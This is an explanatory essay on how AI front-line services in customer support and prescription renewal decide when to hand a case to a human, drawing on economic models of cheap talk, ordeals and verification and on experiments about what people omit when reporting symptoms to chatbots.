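# Escalation to humans when users must report that their own case is unusual

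## How an AI service decides when to bring in a person

Many companies and clinics now have an AI system respond first to requests, such as a customer's question about a bill or a patient's request for more of a medicine. The AI acts as a gatekeeper, settling routine requests and passing the rest to a human expert, such as a service agent or a clinician. Passing a case to a human is called escalation, or hand-off.

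A gatekeeper often decides which cases to pass on through self-report routing, in which escalation depends on what users say about their own case. A flag is anything a user says or ticks that should trigger escalation. Flags are meant to catch unusual cases, defined here as those that the routine path would handle wrongly and a human would handle better, whether or not the user knows it. By this definition, a common complaint like dizziness can make a case unusual, while a rare illness with no bearing on the request does not.

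*Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) describes about the simplest form of the arrangement. A bot rephrases the client's question and asks whether that is what the client meant. If so, it gives an answer and asks whether the answer was satisfactory. If the client says no at either point, the question goes to a human operator. The client's place in the queue dates from the first message, so trying the bot doesn't lengthen the wait. The model assumes that the bot can identify questions it cannot answer and, less explicitly, that clients can tell a good answer from a bad one. The second assumption is reasonable for setting up a Wi-Fi connection, one of the paper's intended uses, because a wrong answer soon becomes obvious, but a patient may not discover for months that an answer was wrong.

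### Two requests, from first message to outcome

Both cases below are invented. The steps in the medical case follow the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which sets the terms for a pilot in which software renews prescriptions.

Ruth is 61, has taken lisinopril for high blood pressure for years, and has run out of refills. She requests more through a renewal service on her phone. The service checks her identity, asks for a photograph of the pill bottle, and confirms that the name, drug and dose on the label match her latest prescription in pharmacy records. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether she has had any side effects or new diagnoses, medicines or allergies. Ruth has felt dizzy on standing up for about a month, but she blames the hot weather,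 so she answers that she has no side effects and that nothing has changed. Nothing in her answers causes the software to hold the request, and the renewal reaches her pharmacy within minutes. But the dose is now pushing her blood pressure too low, and six weeks later she faints in her kitchen and breaks a wrist. If she had typed the word "dizzy", a physician would have looked at the case, probably asked for a blood-pressure reading, and perhaps lowered the dose.

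Daniel cancelled his internet service by phone in the spring, but the employee who took the call never entered the cancellation, and the provider has now charged him $89. He tells the provider's chat assistant that he doesn't understand the charge. The assistant looks up the account, finds it active, and explains the monthly fee. He writes that the charge is wrong and gets the same explanation, this time with the invoice. On his third try, he asks for a person. The assistant transfers him, with the transcript, to a human agent, who asks when he cancelled, finds the call in the phone log, and refunds the money.

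*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, describes both of Daniel's obstacles. A rigid system may recognise a dispute only if the customer uses particular words, and a bot may answer a dispute by repeating the record that the customer says is wrong. Chatbots have improved since 2023, but a better language model that looks up Daniel's account still finds the same active subscription.

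Daniel reached a person because he knew something was wrong and kept saying so. Ruth didn't know.

### Why services leave the flag to the user

Some of the reasons explain why a service has an AI respond first at all. *AB 1609* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on customer-service chatbots, gives the commercial reasons: chatbots handle large volumes of routine enquiries quickly, cheaply and at any hour. The CFPB repeated an estimate that they save about $0.70 per interaction. Doctronic's *Pharmacy Staff Scripts* quotes a $4 fee and says a renewal usually arrives within a few minutes, while going through the doctor's office can take 24 to 72 hours. Medicine also has a shortage of staff. The Utah Department of Commerce says up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to behavioural healthcare, and argues that automatic renewals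 leave clinicians more time for complex and higher-risk patients.

The best explanation for relying on the user to raise the alarm is that asking takes little effort and the user often has information nobody else has, such as Ruth's dizzy spells, which no database contains. Requiring better evidence, where it exists, also has drawbacks. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials considered allowing an AI renewal only with the patient's full health record or after a telehealth appointment. They recommended encouraging both without requiring either. A requirement would restrict access for patients who have no regular doctor or whose doctor's records the service cannot retrieve. The officials also expected only a modest gain in safety, partly because the list of eligible drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

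A service should also respect the user's choice. The Utah agreement lets patients ask for a physician's review at any point in a renewal, whether their concerns are complex or they simply prefer human judgment. The California bill, as it stood in April 2026, would require large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request. A service that respects this choice cannot make people justify asking for a human, so it has to hand over some cases it would rather have kept with the AI.

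### What can trigger a hand-off

The simplest trigger is the user's own request. Microsoft's documentation for building AI agents gives the example of a customer who types "talk to agent" during a conversation. Fin, an AI customer-service agent sold by a company of the same name, transfers the user immediately after a clear request for a human. If the user says only "agent" or "support", it offers a transfer, but only once per conversation. A remark that something is odd can also trigger escalation, but the user must notice the oddity, think it worth mentioning, and describe it in words the software recognises. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, objects to software that judges medical need by how well a patient can describe illness in recognisable language.

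Fixed questions about warning signs take away part of that burden, though even a good list covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. For three drugs that reduce clotting, the Utah memorandum proposes that the service ask before every refill about signs of bleeding, neurological symptoms, certain newly started painkillers, and recent or planned invasive procedures. A single "yes" sends the case to a physician. The user no longer has to volunteer anything but does have to answer correctly, which depends a good deal on the wording. Ruth can answer "Do you feel dizzy when you stand up?" from what she has felt, but to answer "Any side effects?" she has to work out what is causing her dizziness. The memorandum's bleeding questions are mostly about symptoms users can notice themselves, such as unusual bruising and prolonged bleeding after minor injuries.

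A service can also escalate on the model's own judgment. Deferral is a model's own decision to pass a case on without a flag from the user. *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for contact between AI agents and people, has three conditions for it:

- the model's confidence in its next action falls below a set threshold;
- the action would be irreversible, such as a transfer of funds;
- the agent is stuck in a loop or has used up its permitted number of steps.

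Commercial versions are looser. Twilio's *Escalate to a human agent*, a guide for developers, includes sample instructions for a model to hand over to a person after two failed attempts, when the customer sounds frustrated, or when the conversation involves a billing dispute or account security. Daniel would have reached a person after his second message under that last rule, if the model had classified it as a dispute. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao that first decides which incoming chats the AI may attempt. Monitoring software then checks the AI's chats for technical problems or upset customers, and human supervisors can take over whenever they think it necessary.

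A service that uses deferral still mostly depends on the user's word, because the model's judgment usually rests on text that the user wrote. Ruth's transcript is tidy and consistent, so it gives a model no reason for low confidence. The Utah memorandum points out that an urgent-care clinician can observe a patient's demeanour, which text messages do not reproduce. A model can ask follow-up questions and look for contradictions, but it can find one only if the user inadvertently reveals one. The exceptions in *A2H*, irreversible actions and step limits, do not depend on the user's account, but they also reveal little about whether the case is unusual.

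The real alternative to relying on users' reports is to check outside records and measurements. In the Utah agreement, a pharmacy record that shows a newer prescription with a different dose sends the case to a physician, whatever the patient typed. How much such a check can catch depends on the record. A list of filled prescriptions would not have helped Ruth, but a full health record might have, since it can include blood-pressure trends, laboratory results and, in the memorandum's words, problems that "may not be volunteered by the patient". Customer-service firms use data in a similar way. Fin lets a business escalate automatically when an order exceeds a certain value or when the customer is on a VIP list. Those rules pick out cases where a mistake would be expensive, which are not necessarily the cases where the AI is likely to make one. Records can also be wrong, as Daniel's was.

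The last trigger is human review of cases that nobody flagged. Under the Utah agreement, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month after the early phases of closer checking. Random selection doesn't depend on what the user reports, but the record the physician reads may depend on it heavily. A physician who sees only Ruth's transcript, for example, would see a woman with no side effects and approve the renewal. This sampling is good at finding cases where the AI misread what patients wrote, but someone has to call the patient or open another record to find what was left out.

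### Four outcomes and who pays for them

Cross the two kinds of case with the two things a user can do, and there are four possible outcomes.

| | User flags the case | User does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual case | A person takes over, as intended | Missed case: the AI handles it wrongly, and the user bears most of the cost |
| Routine case | Needless hand-off: the service pays for staff time, and other users wait longer | The AI settles it, as intended |

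Medicine calls the two errors under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage, which means rating it as more urgent. Basu lists unnecessary tests, longer waits for everyone else and later bills among the harms of over-triage, so a needless hand-off may also hurt the patient who gets it. A missed case can in turn have legal consequences for the service. The Utah Department of Commerce stresses that its agreements with AI companies leave patients' legal remedies intact. But to use those remedies, someone in Ruth's position would first have to connect a broken wrist with a form she filled in six weeks earlier.

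Declan Ivory, Fin's head of customer support, describes the same trade-off from the company's side in Fin's *Drawing the AI-to-human line, and deciding who's accountable for it*. A policy that is too tight gives human staff work the AI could easily have done, while one that is too loose leaves the AI with customers who are vulnerable, already angry, or asking about something with legal consequences. Ivory advises narrow rules, and adds that most customers accept a human when the software offers one, even if the AI could have solved the problem. This account comes from a company that sells the AI agent, but the observation is plausible and matters for design because the offer itself produces hand-offs.

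The two errors also differ in how visible they are. Fin's customers can look up their escalation rate and the reason for each escalation, but a missed case is counted among the requests that the AI settled, at least until the user comes back. Flag sensitivity, the share of unusual cases whose users flag them, would reveal these misses. If 20 in every 100 such users say nothing, it is 80%. A service cannot calculate this from its flags alone, because it doesn't know how many users with unusual cases raised none. Researchers can instead use cases whose right answer they know in advance. Some use a vignette, a short written case for testing a person or a model, and others use a simulated user, a language model that plays a patient or customer under set instructions.

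### Three ways a flag fails

Sometimes users do not know that their case is unusual. Ruth did not, so asking her to be honest would not have changed her answer.

Sometimes the user knows a relevant fact but does not report it. A patient may be embarrassed about drinking, or think a symptom is too trivial to mention. Both this patient and Ruth are underreporting, which means leaving out or playing down, knowingly or not, facts that would have triggered escalation.

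Sometimes a user flags a routine case as unusual. Some users do this by gaming the system, which means shaping their answers to get a preferred route. For example, a customer who wants to know when a parcel will arrive may say "dispute" after learning that the word gets past the bot. Many other people raise false flags because they are sincerely worried about their routine cases.

Users can also game the questions to avoid being sent to a human. A patient at a pharmacy counter who has run out of pills has a reason to answer "no" to the side-effects question if they guess that "yes" means waiting for a physician. That answer is both underreporting and gaming. It produces the same transcript as Ruth's but needs a different remedy. A plainer question about dizziness would probably have caught Ruth's case, but it would do little to get a truthful answer from a patient who has already decided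 to leave with the medicine that day.

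## Theory: when a user's own flag carries information

Ruth and the patient at the pharmacy counter send the service the same clean form for different reasons, and a short formula separates them. Flag sensitivity is the product of two chances:

*flag sensitivity = chance that a user recognises an unusual case × chance that a user who recognises it says so*

Flag sensitivity has two parts, recognition and reporting. If 75% of users with unusual cases recognise them, and 80% of those users say so, flag sensitivity is 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. A patient who answers "yes" to a plain question about dizziness counts as recognising the case, even without knowing why dizziness matters, because whoever wrote the question knew. Someone who leaves out a symptom because it seems trivial has failed at recognition, while someone who is too embarrassed to mention it has failed at reporting.

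Incentives such as a reward for speaking up or a penalty for silence can change only what people choose to report, and Ruth did not know she had anything to report. In the example, even a perfect incentive would raise reporting to 100% but flag sensitivity only to 75%. If a service pressed people who see nothing wrong to flag anyway, staff would learn nothing, because users with routine cases also see nothing wrong and would flag just as often. In *Strategic sorting* (2020), the economist Richard Zeckhauser similarly argues that if people judge their own benefit from a treatment badly, making the treatment harder to get burdens them without doing much to sort them. The main exception is someone who knows about the incentive in advance and finds out more, for instance by taking their own blood pressure before asking for a renewal.

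Otherwise, raising recognition takes better questions or better information, and even these don't always shorten the queue. *Information Granularity* (2024) models patients who choose between an in-person visit, which always works, and a telemedicine visit, which may not. Telling patients more precisely how well telemedicine suits them maximises the demand the system can handle, but does not always minimise the average wait. *Can AI Help Improve Acute Care Operations?* models AI tools that advise patients where to seek urgent care, and similarly finds that, without regulation, an informative tool can make the whole system perform worse. This is probably because patients choose what is best for themselves and ignore the delay they cause others. Better information can still be worth a longer wait. Ruth would have been better off knowing that her dizziness was important, even if she had then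 joined a longer queue.

### Why free claims lose their meaning

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can check it. Ticking a box marked "urgent" comes close. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard analysis. In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several broad ranges the truth falls into. Under some further assumptions, messages become more informative as the two sides' interests move closer together.

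A numerical example shows why precise reports break down. Suppose severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a clinic matches its response to the average severity of the patients who send a given message. Every patient wants a response 10 points stronger than their condition warrants. Exact scores can't last, because a patient at 50 would report 60 and the clinic would learn to discount the number. But a scale with two broad categories can be stable. If patients below 30 say "mild" and the rest say "severe", the clinic responds at 15 and 65. A patient at exactly 30 wants 40, which is 25 points from either response, so nobody gains by switching. A scale with three honest categories would be unstable. If patients want 25 points more than their condition warrants, even the "mild" category disappears, so everyone says "severe" and the clinic learns nothing from the message.

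Schottmüller (2013), in *Cost incentives for doctors*, applies this reasoning to insured patients. In an example with three possible diseases, the patient feels either little pain or strong pain, and the doctor separately finds a normal or an unusual heartbeat. If the doctor cares only about the patient's health, the patient reports pain honestly. If the doctor also weighs the cost of treatment, a patient with little pain has a slightly higher expected benefit from claiming strong pain (9.5) than from honesty (9.4), because the claim secures the most expensive treatment. The doctor foresees this and relies on the heartbeat alone. As a result, 8% of all patients go untreated for the most serious disease despite truthfully reporting strong pain.

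An AI service meant to save staff time is in much the same position as the cost-conscious doctor. If it disregards users' reports, honest users suffer, just as patients who told the truth about their pain go untreated because those with little pain had a motive to exaggerate. Schottmüller points out that the problem is smaller when the doctor can find the answer without the patient's help, as with an X-ray of a broken leg.

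Cheap talk can work well when both sides want the same thing. A customer who can find out from a bot in seconds when a parcel will arrive has no reason to ask for a person. Flags that users can raise freely become unreliable when users with routine cases would also be better off with a human.

### Putting a price on the flag

A service can make flags more informative by attaching a cost that only some users will find worth paying. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, call such a cost an ordeal when it is a pure burden that benefits nobody else. In their example, one welfare applicant would gain 100 units from a payment and another only 10. If applying costs 11 units, only the person who gains 100 will apply. The same condition for a flag is:

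*what a routine user gains from a human < cost of flagging < what a user with an unusual case gains from a human*

Suppose talking to a human would save a routine user 10 minutes of rephrasing and a user with an unusual case 40 minutes of correcting a wrong answer. Either user must wait 20 minutes for the human, so by flagging, the routine user would lose 10 minutes and the user with the unusual case would gain 20. Only users with unusual cases flag, so staff can believe every flag. Everyone would flag if the wait were under 10 minutes, and nobody would if it were over 40.

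Now suppose the chatbot is so poor that a routine user would save 25 minutes with a human. Even after a 20-minute wait, this user gains 5 minutes by flagging, so everyone flags, and unusual cases are no more common among the flags than among all contacts. The queue would then grow until some routine users gave up, at a wait of about 25 minutes. The service could make everyone who flags wait 30 minutes so that only people with unusual cases would flag, but they would then wait longer because the chatbot serves routine users badly.

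Fixing the chatbot is the better remedy, but another is to reduce the time customers lose when it fails. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, compare the wait for a live agent with the expected time through a chatbot, which includes the chance that it fails and the customer has to queue. They suggest giving customers faster access to an agent after the chatbot fails, which makes it less risky for a routine user to try the chatbot honestly. The system that Oshrat and colleagues describe has a similar effect, because the client's place in the queue dates from the first message.

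The condition depends on what users expect to gain, which may differ from what they would actually gain. Ruth expected nothing from a physician, so even a one-minute wait would have been too long. A wait also discourages people who are only half sure. A user who thinks there is a 30% chance that the case is unusual expects to save 19 minutes (0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10) and won't wait 20. With a 20-minute wait, users flag only if they put the chance above one in three. Many services, especially medical ones, would want to hear from people who are much less certain than that.

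### What happens to 10,000 contacts

In practice, flags will rarely sort users perfectly. Suppose a hypothetical service has 10,000 contacts, of which 400 are unusual. Users flag 60% of the unusual cases, which is 240, and 5% of the 9,600 routine ones, which is 480. The result is 720 escalations, with 160 unusual cases missed.

Users with unusual cases are 12 times as likely to flag them as users with routine cases, so a flag is informative. But two out of three flags are false, because routine cases outnumber unusual ones by 24 to 1. At the recognition and reporting rates assumed earlier, 100 of the 160 missed cases belong to users who never recognised that their case was unusual, and the other 60 to users who recognised it but didn't report it. Even a perfect incentive to report would recover only those 60.

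If staff have room for only 500 of the 720 flagged cases and pick them at random, about 167 unusual cases reach a human. The other 73 users who correctly flagged an unusual case get no more help than if they had said nothing. Gaming makes this worse. If routine users flagged 20% of the time instead of 5%, only about 56 unusual cases would reach a human, even though users with unusual cases behaved as before.

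The service might add a detector, a model that reads unflagged conversations and escalates any that look unusual. If it catches 70% of the 160 missed cases and wrongly escalates 8% of the other 9,120 unflagged ones, it would find 112 more unusual cases and add about 730 false alarms.

| | Users' flags only | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the queue for a human | 720 | about 1,562 |
| Unusual cases in that queue | 240 | 352 |
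| Unusual cases missed altogether | 160 | 48 |
| Unusual cases seen, if staff take 500 at random | about 167 | about 113 |

The number of missed cases falls by more than two-thirds, but with the same staff, fewer unusual cases reach a person. Only 13% of the detector's flags are right, compared with 33% of users' flags, so adding them lowers the share of unusual cases in the queue. If staff dealt with users' flags first, those would fill all 500 places and nobody would look at the detector's flags. To benefit from the detector, the service needs more staff or a better way to rank the queue.

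Even the figure of 48 is optimistic, because it assumes that the detector works as well on silent users as it might on a test set of unusual cases. But the detector reads what users write, and users who don't flag a problem, like Ruth, also tend to write less about it. A developer might measure a 70% catch rate on conversations that mention symptoms but get only 30% on silent users, in which case the detector would miss 112 of the 160.

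### Deciding who gets scarce human time

*Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (Shumsky and Pinker, 2003) models a gatekeeper who either treats a problem or refers it to a specialist. The gatekeeper is less likely to succeed with complex problems, so the firm can work out the best referral rate from the costs of treatment by each. But if only the gatekeeper can see how complex a problem is, bonuses based solely on the referral rate don't always produce the best result. A company that judges its AI by its escalation rate should be similarly cautious, because the AI could escalate the right number of cases and still choose the wrong ones.

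A gatekeeper's own workload also affects referrals. Freeman, Savva and Scholtes (2017), in *Gatekeepers at work*, found that busier midwives in a maternity unit gave fewer epidurals to women with straightforward needs and referred more women to specialists. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, treat a chatbot as able to take a virtually unlimited number of requests, whereas a human agent's best moment to transfer a customer depends on congestion and on how many solutions the agent has already tried. For an AI gatekeeper, then, the shortage is almost entirely among the people who receive its hand-offs.

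Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule for a language model backed by a limited number of experts. The system should pass a case on if:

*chance of a wrong answer × cost of a wrong answer > cost of a review + cost of the delay it adds for others*

The delay usually does more harm when the queue is long, so whether a case merits human review can depend on how busy staff are. For the 10,000 contacts, suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as losing 100 minutes of staff time. The expected harm of leaving a case with the AI is then about 33 minutes if the user flagged it and 13 if only the detector did. If a review uses the equivalent of 20 minutes, including the added delay, staff should review the cases users flagged and leave those only the detector flagged. If staff are idle and a review uses 10 minutes, they should review both. A service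 that can tell a possible haemorrhage from a late parcel should set the harm of a wrong answer separately for each.

Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that the system gets feedback on the AI's accuracy only after an expert reviews a case it passed on. If the AI happens to do well on a few early cases of some type, the system may stop passing that type on and never get the feedback that would correct this mistake. Their algorithm avoids this by assuming a pessimistic accuracy for the AI until enough reviews have come in.

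A service that relies on users' flags has the same blind spot. Its staff see the 240 genuine flags and 480 false ones but not the 160 missed cases, so they might reasonably conclude that users flag too often. The model also assumes that the experts are always right, but a physician reading only Ruth's transcript would not always be right.

### The remedies and the people they harm

Making people wait or go to some other trouble can work well if they know how much they need the service. Zeckhauser describes a trial in Kenya that compared free home delivery of chlorine for drinking water with vouchers that people had to redeem at a local market. The vouchers greatly reduced the amount of chlorine handed out but barely reduced the amount people used to treat their water, because most of the chlorine saved would have sat unused.

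Illness is a harder case, because waiting may do the most damage to those who most need care. Zeckhauser cites a Canadian study in which patients with eating disorders were more likely to drop out as the wait for treatment grew, and some of those with the riskiest histories never got any. Waiting is also harder for some people for reasons unrelated to medical need. A very sick single parent with three young children may be unable to wait, and an hourly worker loses pay. Nichols and Zeckhauser conclude that an ordeal must burden impostors substantially more than the people it is meant to help. A chat queue can easily do the opposite. An office worker with a routine question can leave the window open and keep working, while someone who feels faint may give up.

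A long wait can also reduce what the human can achieve. In the Taobao experiment, Wang and colleagues found that when humans took over because a request was beyond the AI's abilities, customer ratings and repeat contacts were about the same as in chats that humans had handled from the start. But humans were much less able to rescue the service when they took over because the customer was already upset.

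Verification makes a false claim less likely to succeed. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a single prize that several people want. In the best scheme, one person wins by default, without being checked, unless someone else makes a high enough claim. In that case, the organiser checks the highest claim and awards the prize to the person who made it only if it is true.

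Erlanson and Kleiner (2024), in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*, extend the problem to several identical prizes and a smaller number of checks. A liar wins only if nobody checks the claim, so lying doesn't pay as long as:

*chance that a claim is checked ≥ chance that the claim wins − chance that the lowest claim wins*

Suppose that 90 of every 100 users who flag their case would get a human, and that a lottery gives a human to 30 of every 100 who don't flag. If staff check 60 of those 90 flags, a false flag succeeds only 30 times in 100, which is no better than the lottery. Without the lottery, staff would have to check all 90 to remove the advantage of flagging falsely. Giving some users who claimed very little access to a human at random is therefore worthwhile, because it removes much of their reason to lie.

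This result is hard to use for escalation. With 9,280 unflagged contacts, setting aside 100 of the 500 places for a lottery gives each of those users about a 1% chance, so staff would still have to check nearly every flag they granted. More basically, checking whether a case is unusual often takes the same human time that the user is asking for. Verification saves effort only if something quicker can settle the matter, such as a pharmacy record or an order history. Relying on records, however, harms people whose records are wrong. An automatic check of Daniel's account, for example, would have classed his truthful complaint as false and kept him from anyone who could correct the record.

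Random audits of unflagged cases can find people who never recognised a problem, provided the reviewer looks beyond the transcript. Only 160 of the 9,280 unflagged contacts are unusual, so 100 audits would find one or two unusual cases, while giving the same 100 places to users who flagged would find about 33. Because audits take places from users waiting with genuine flags, they are much better for estimating flag sensitivity than for finding individual cases. They may also discourage people from hiding a symptom to avoid a physician, if the audit comes before the medicine is released.

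The last remedy is to penalise users whose claims turn out to be false. Most services could impose only a limited penalty, perhaps a small fee or a lower place in the queue next time. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) analyses a contest in which the organiser can impose a limited punishment on a winner who lied. With many contestants, the best scheme puts everyone above a threshold on a shortlist, adds a fraction of those below it, and picks a winner at random. So if penalties are weak, even the best scheme lets some weaker candidates through. In a service, a penalty would also fall on users who were sincerely worried but wrong. The user who saw a 30% chance of a problem already found a 20-minute wait slightly too long, and a possible fine would give them another reason to stay silent.

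Penalising silence may backfire too. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models asset sales and finds that sellers disclose what they know less often as the damages for withholding it rise. Patients aren't selling an asset, so the result applies to them only loosely, but it is a reason to doubt that harsher penalties always bring more honesty. A penalty would also have to distinguish people who conceal something from people who have nothing to tell. *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* (Grubb, 2011) shows that someone with bad news can partly hide it by staying silent, because other people are silent when they have no news. Ruth provides this kind of cover for the patient at the pharmacy counter, and a service that punished everyone who left out a side effect would punish her as well.

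## Experiments on what people tell an AI and leave out

In the models above, a user's report is a choice that incentives can influence. In experiments, what people report also depends on who they think will read it, and many leave out important facts they have no reason to hide.

### Writing for a chatbot or for a physician

In a study published in *Nature Health* in 2026, the psychologists Moritz Reis and Wilfried Kunde and their colleagues asked 500 people to write simulated symptom reports about two common conditions, unusual headaches and flu-like symptoms. Participants believed that either an AI chatbot or a human doctor would read the reports. The study tested how well such reports would support a judgment of urgency, according to the University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026). Reports for the chatbot were less suitable for judging urgency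 and were shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6 for the doctor.

That is a gap of about 27 characters, or 10.5%. The sentence "I get dizzy when I stand up" is 27 characters long, and Ruth's physician needed little more than that.

The average doesn't show what kind of text went missing. A drop of about 27 characters could mean that every participant left out a greeting and a thank-you, which would have changed no triage decision, or that one in five left out a 135-character account of how the headache began, in which case some of them might have stayed at home with an emergency. The drop in suitability suggests that at least some useful content was lost. The size of that drop matters much more than the change in length, but the university doesn't report it.

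A few words can change an AI's recommendation when a case is borderline. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.7 to 36.6, so the true size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap that Reis and colleagues found could therefore plausibly change the outcome for a patient whose case is borderline, but would probably make no difference to most others.

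The effect also appeared among participants who had the relevant symptoms at the time, not only among those describing an imaginary headache, who had little reason to be thorough. But even the participants with symptoms were taking part in a study rather than seeking care, and a patient frightened by a headache has more to lose by leaving something out.

### Uniqueness neglect and a simpler explanation

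The experiment found that the supposed reader affected the reports. Kunde interprets this as a result of uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine ignores what is particular about a person and only matches standard patterns. Someone who believes this may see little point in giving a chatbot the particulars. The University of Würzburg calls this a likely reason, and adds that doubts about the software's diagnostic ability and worries about privacy may also play a part.

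Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that people prefer human healthcare providers partly because of "uniqueness neglect", the concern that an AI will not account for their unique characteristics and circumstances. In their experiments, people were less likely to use healthcare from an automated provider and would pay less for it. This resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unique. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

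Critics pointed out that people in these experiments preferred the AI once they knew it performed better. Longoni and Bonezzi (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that people weigh their reluctance to use AI care alongside other considerations, including cost and performance, and that they do not always reject it.

This evidence is about whether people will use medical AI, and doesn't directly show how much they tell it once they do. Reluctance could plausibly lead to shorter reports, but that needs separate evidence. One test would be to repeat the symptom-report experiment with a chatbot that participants believe is personalised. If uniqueness neglect is the cause, the gap in report length should shrink.

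Habit could also produce the gap. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier research in which people wrote short, simple messages to chatbots, often just keywords, as they would to a search engine. Someone who has spent twenty years typing keywords into a search box may do the same with a chatbot, even if they have never considered whether it neglects their uniqueness. Assurances of personal attention might help if the cause is uniqueness neglect, while an example of a full description might be enough to break a habit.

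Feeling unique is also a poor guide to whether someone's case is unusual. People who think of themselves as special may ask for a human more often, and some of them will be right. But someone with an unusual case may not feel unique, as with Ruth, who thought she was feeling the heat like everyone else.

### Facts that people do not know are important

Bean, a researcher at the University of Oxford, and colleagues tracked medical facts through whole conversations. In their study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), 1,298 adults in the UK each worked through up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026). Each scenario contained more information than the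 case required, so participants had to pick out what was relevant. They then chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice.

Three groups consulted a chatbot, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. When the chatbots were given the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The fourth group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot groups, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

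In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three models. So of the 60 percentage points lost, about 26 were lost before the chatbot made a correct suggestion and about 34 afterwards, when participants left the suggestion out of their answers. Choosing was hard because the chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions, and only 34% of these were correct.

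The earlier loss is more worrying for self-report routing, because a service that decides for itself whether to call a physician needs the facts from the patient, even if the patient can't pick the right diagnosis from a list. But the chatbots caused some of that loss. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one received the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

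Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario, to see what participants had left out. In 16 of them, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants mentioned further symptoms later in 7 of those 16, sometimes because the chatbot asked, and never did in the other 9. Thirty conversations are too few for a precise rate, but omissions were clearly common. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who did not mention how severe the pain was, where it was, or how often it came. Those details would probably have pointed the chatbot to gallstones.

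Embarrassment can explain little of this, because participants were describing an invented patient. They had the facts in writing but often did not know which ones to pass on, so this is mostly a failure of recognition. At least one participant, however, seems to have withheld some information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it. The experiment could overstate the problem, since a person in pain has a stronger reason to describe it than someone paid £2.25 to read about it. It could also understate the problem, since real patients are not given a page containing all the relevant facts.

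Language models did not reproduce these failures when they played the patients. Simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants did. Their scores on each scenario were also unrelated to people's scores on it. A chatbot that performs well with simulated patients may therefore still miss what human patients leave out.

The experiment tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in conversations held between August and October 2024. Current models are much more capable and may also be better at drawing out information. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera, 2026) tested five newer models on 17 scenarios and found that they judged urgency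 better from messages written in a patient's style than under exam conditions, which forced a multiple-choice answer and ruled out clarifying questions.

That is good evidence that the models have improved at their side of the conversation, but no human users took part, so it doesn't show what people would have left out. Saey reports in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, plans further studies over time and in other languages. No repeat with current models and human participants seems to have been published yet. The 34.5% figure is probably out of date as a measure of how well people do with chatbots, but the finding that people don't know which symptoms to mention should stay accurate for longer because it is about the people rather than the models.

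### Facts that people would rather not tell anyone

People may be more willing to share sensitive facts through a computer. *Electronic Symptom Reporting Between Patient and Provider*, a 2012 review of randomised trials, notes that people generally report more symptoms, and more serious ones, through a computer than face to face or by telephone. The review takes this from earlier work, not from the trials it covers. The comparison is also between ways of communicating, and computer-mediated communication includes messages that another person will read. People may therefore report more because they don't have to see that person's reaction.

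This is compatible with the Würzburg result, where everyone wrote their report and only the supposed reader differed. A patient could well find it easier to type something than to say it aloud, and still type less for a chatbot than for a doctor.

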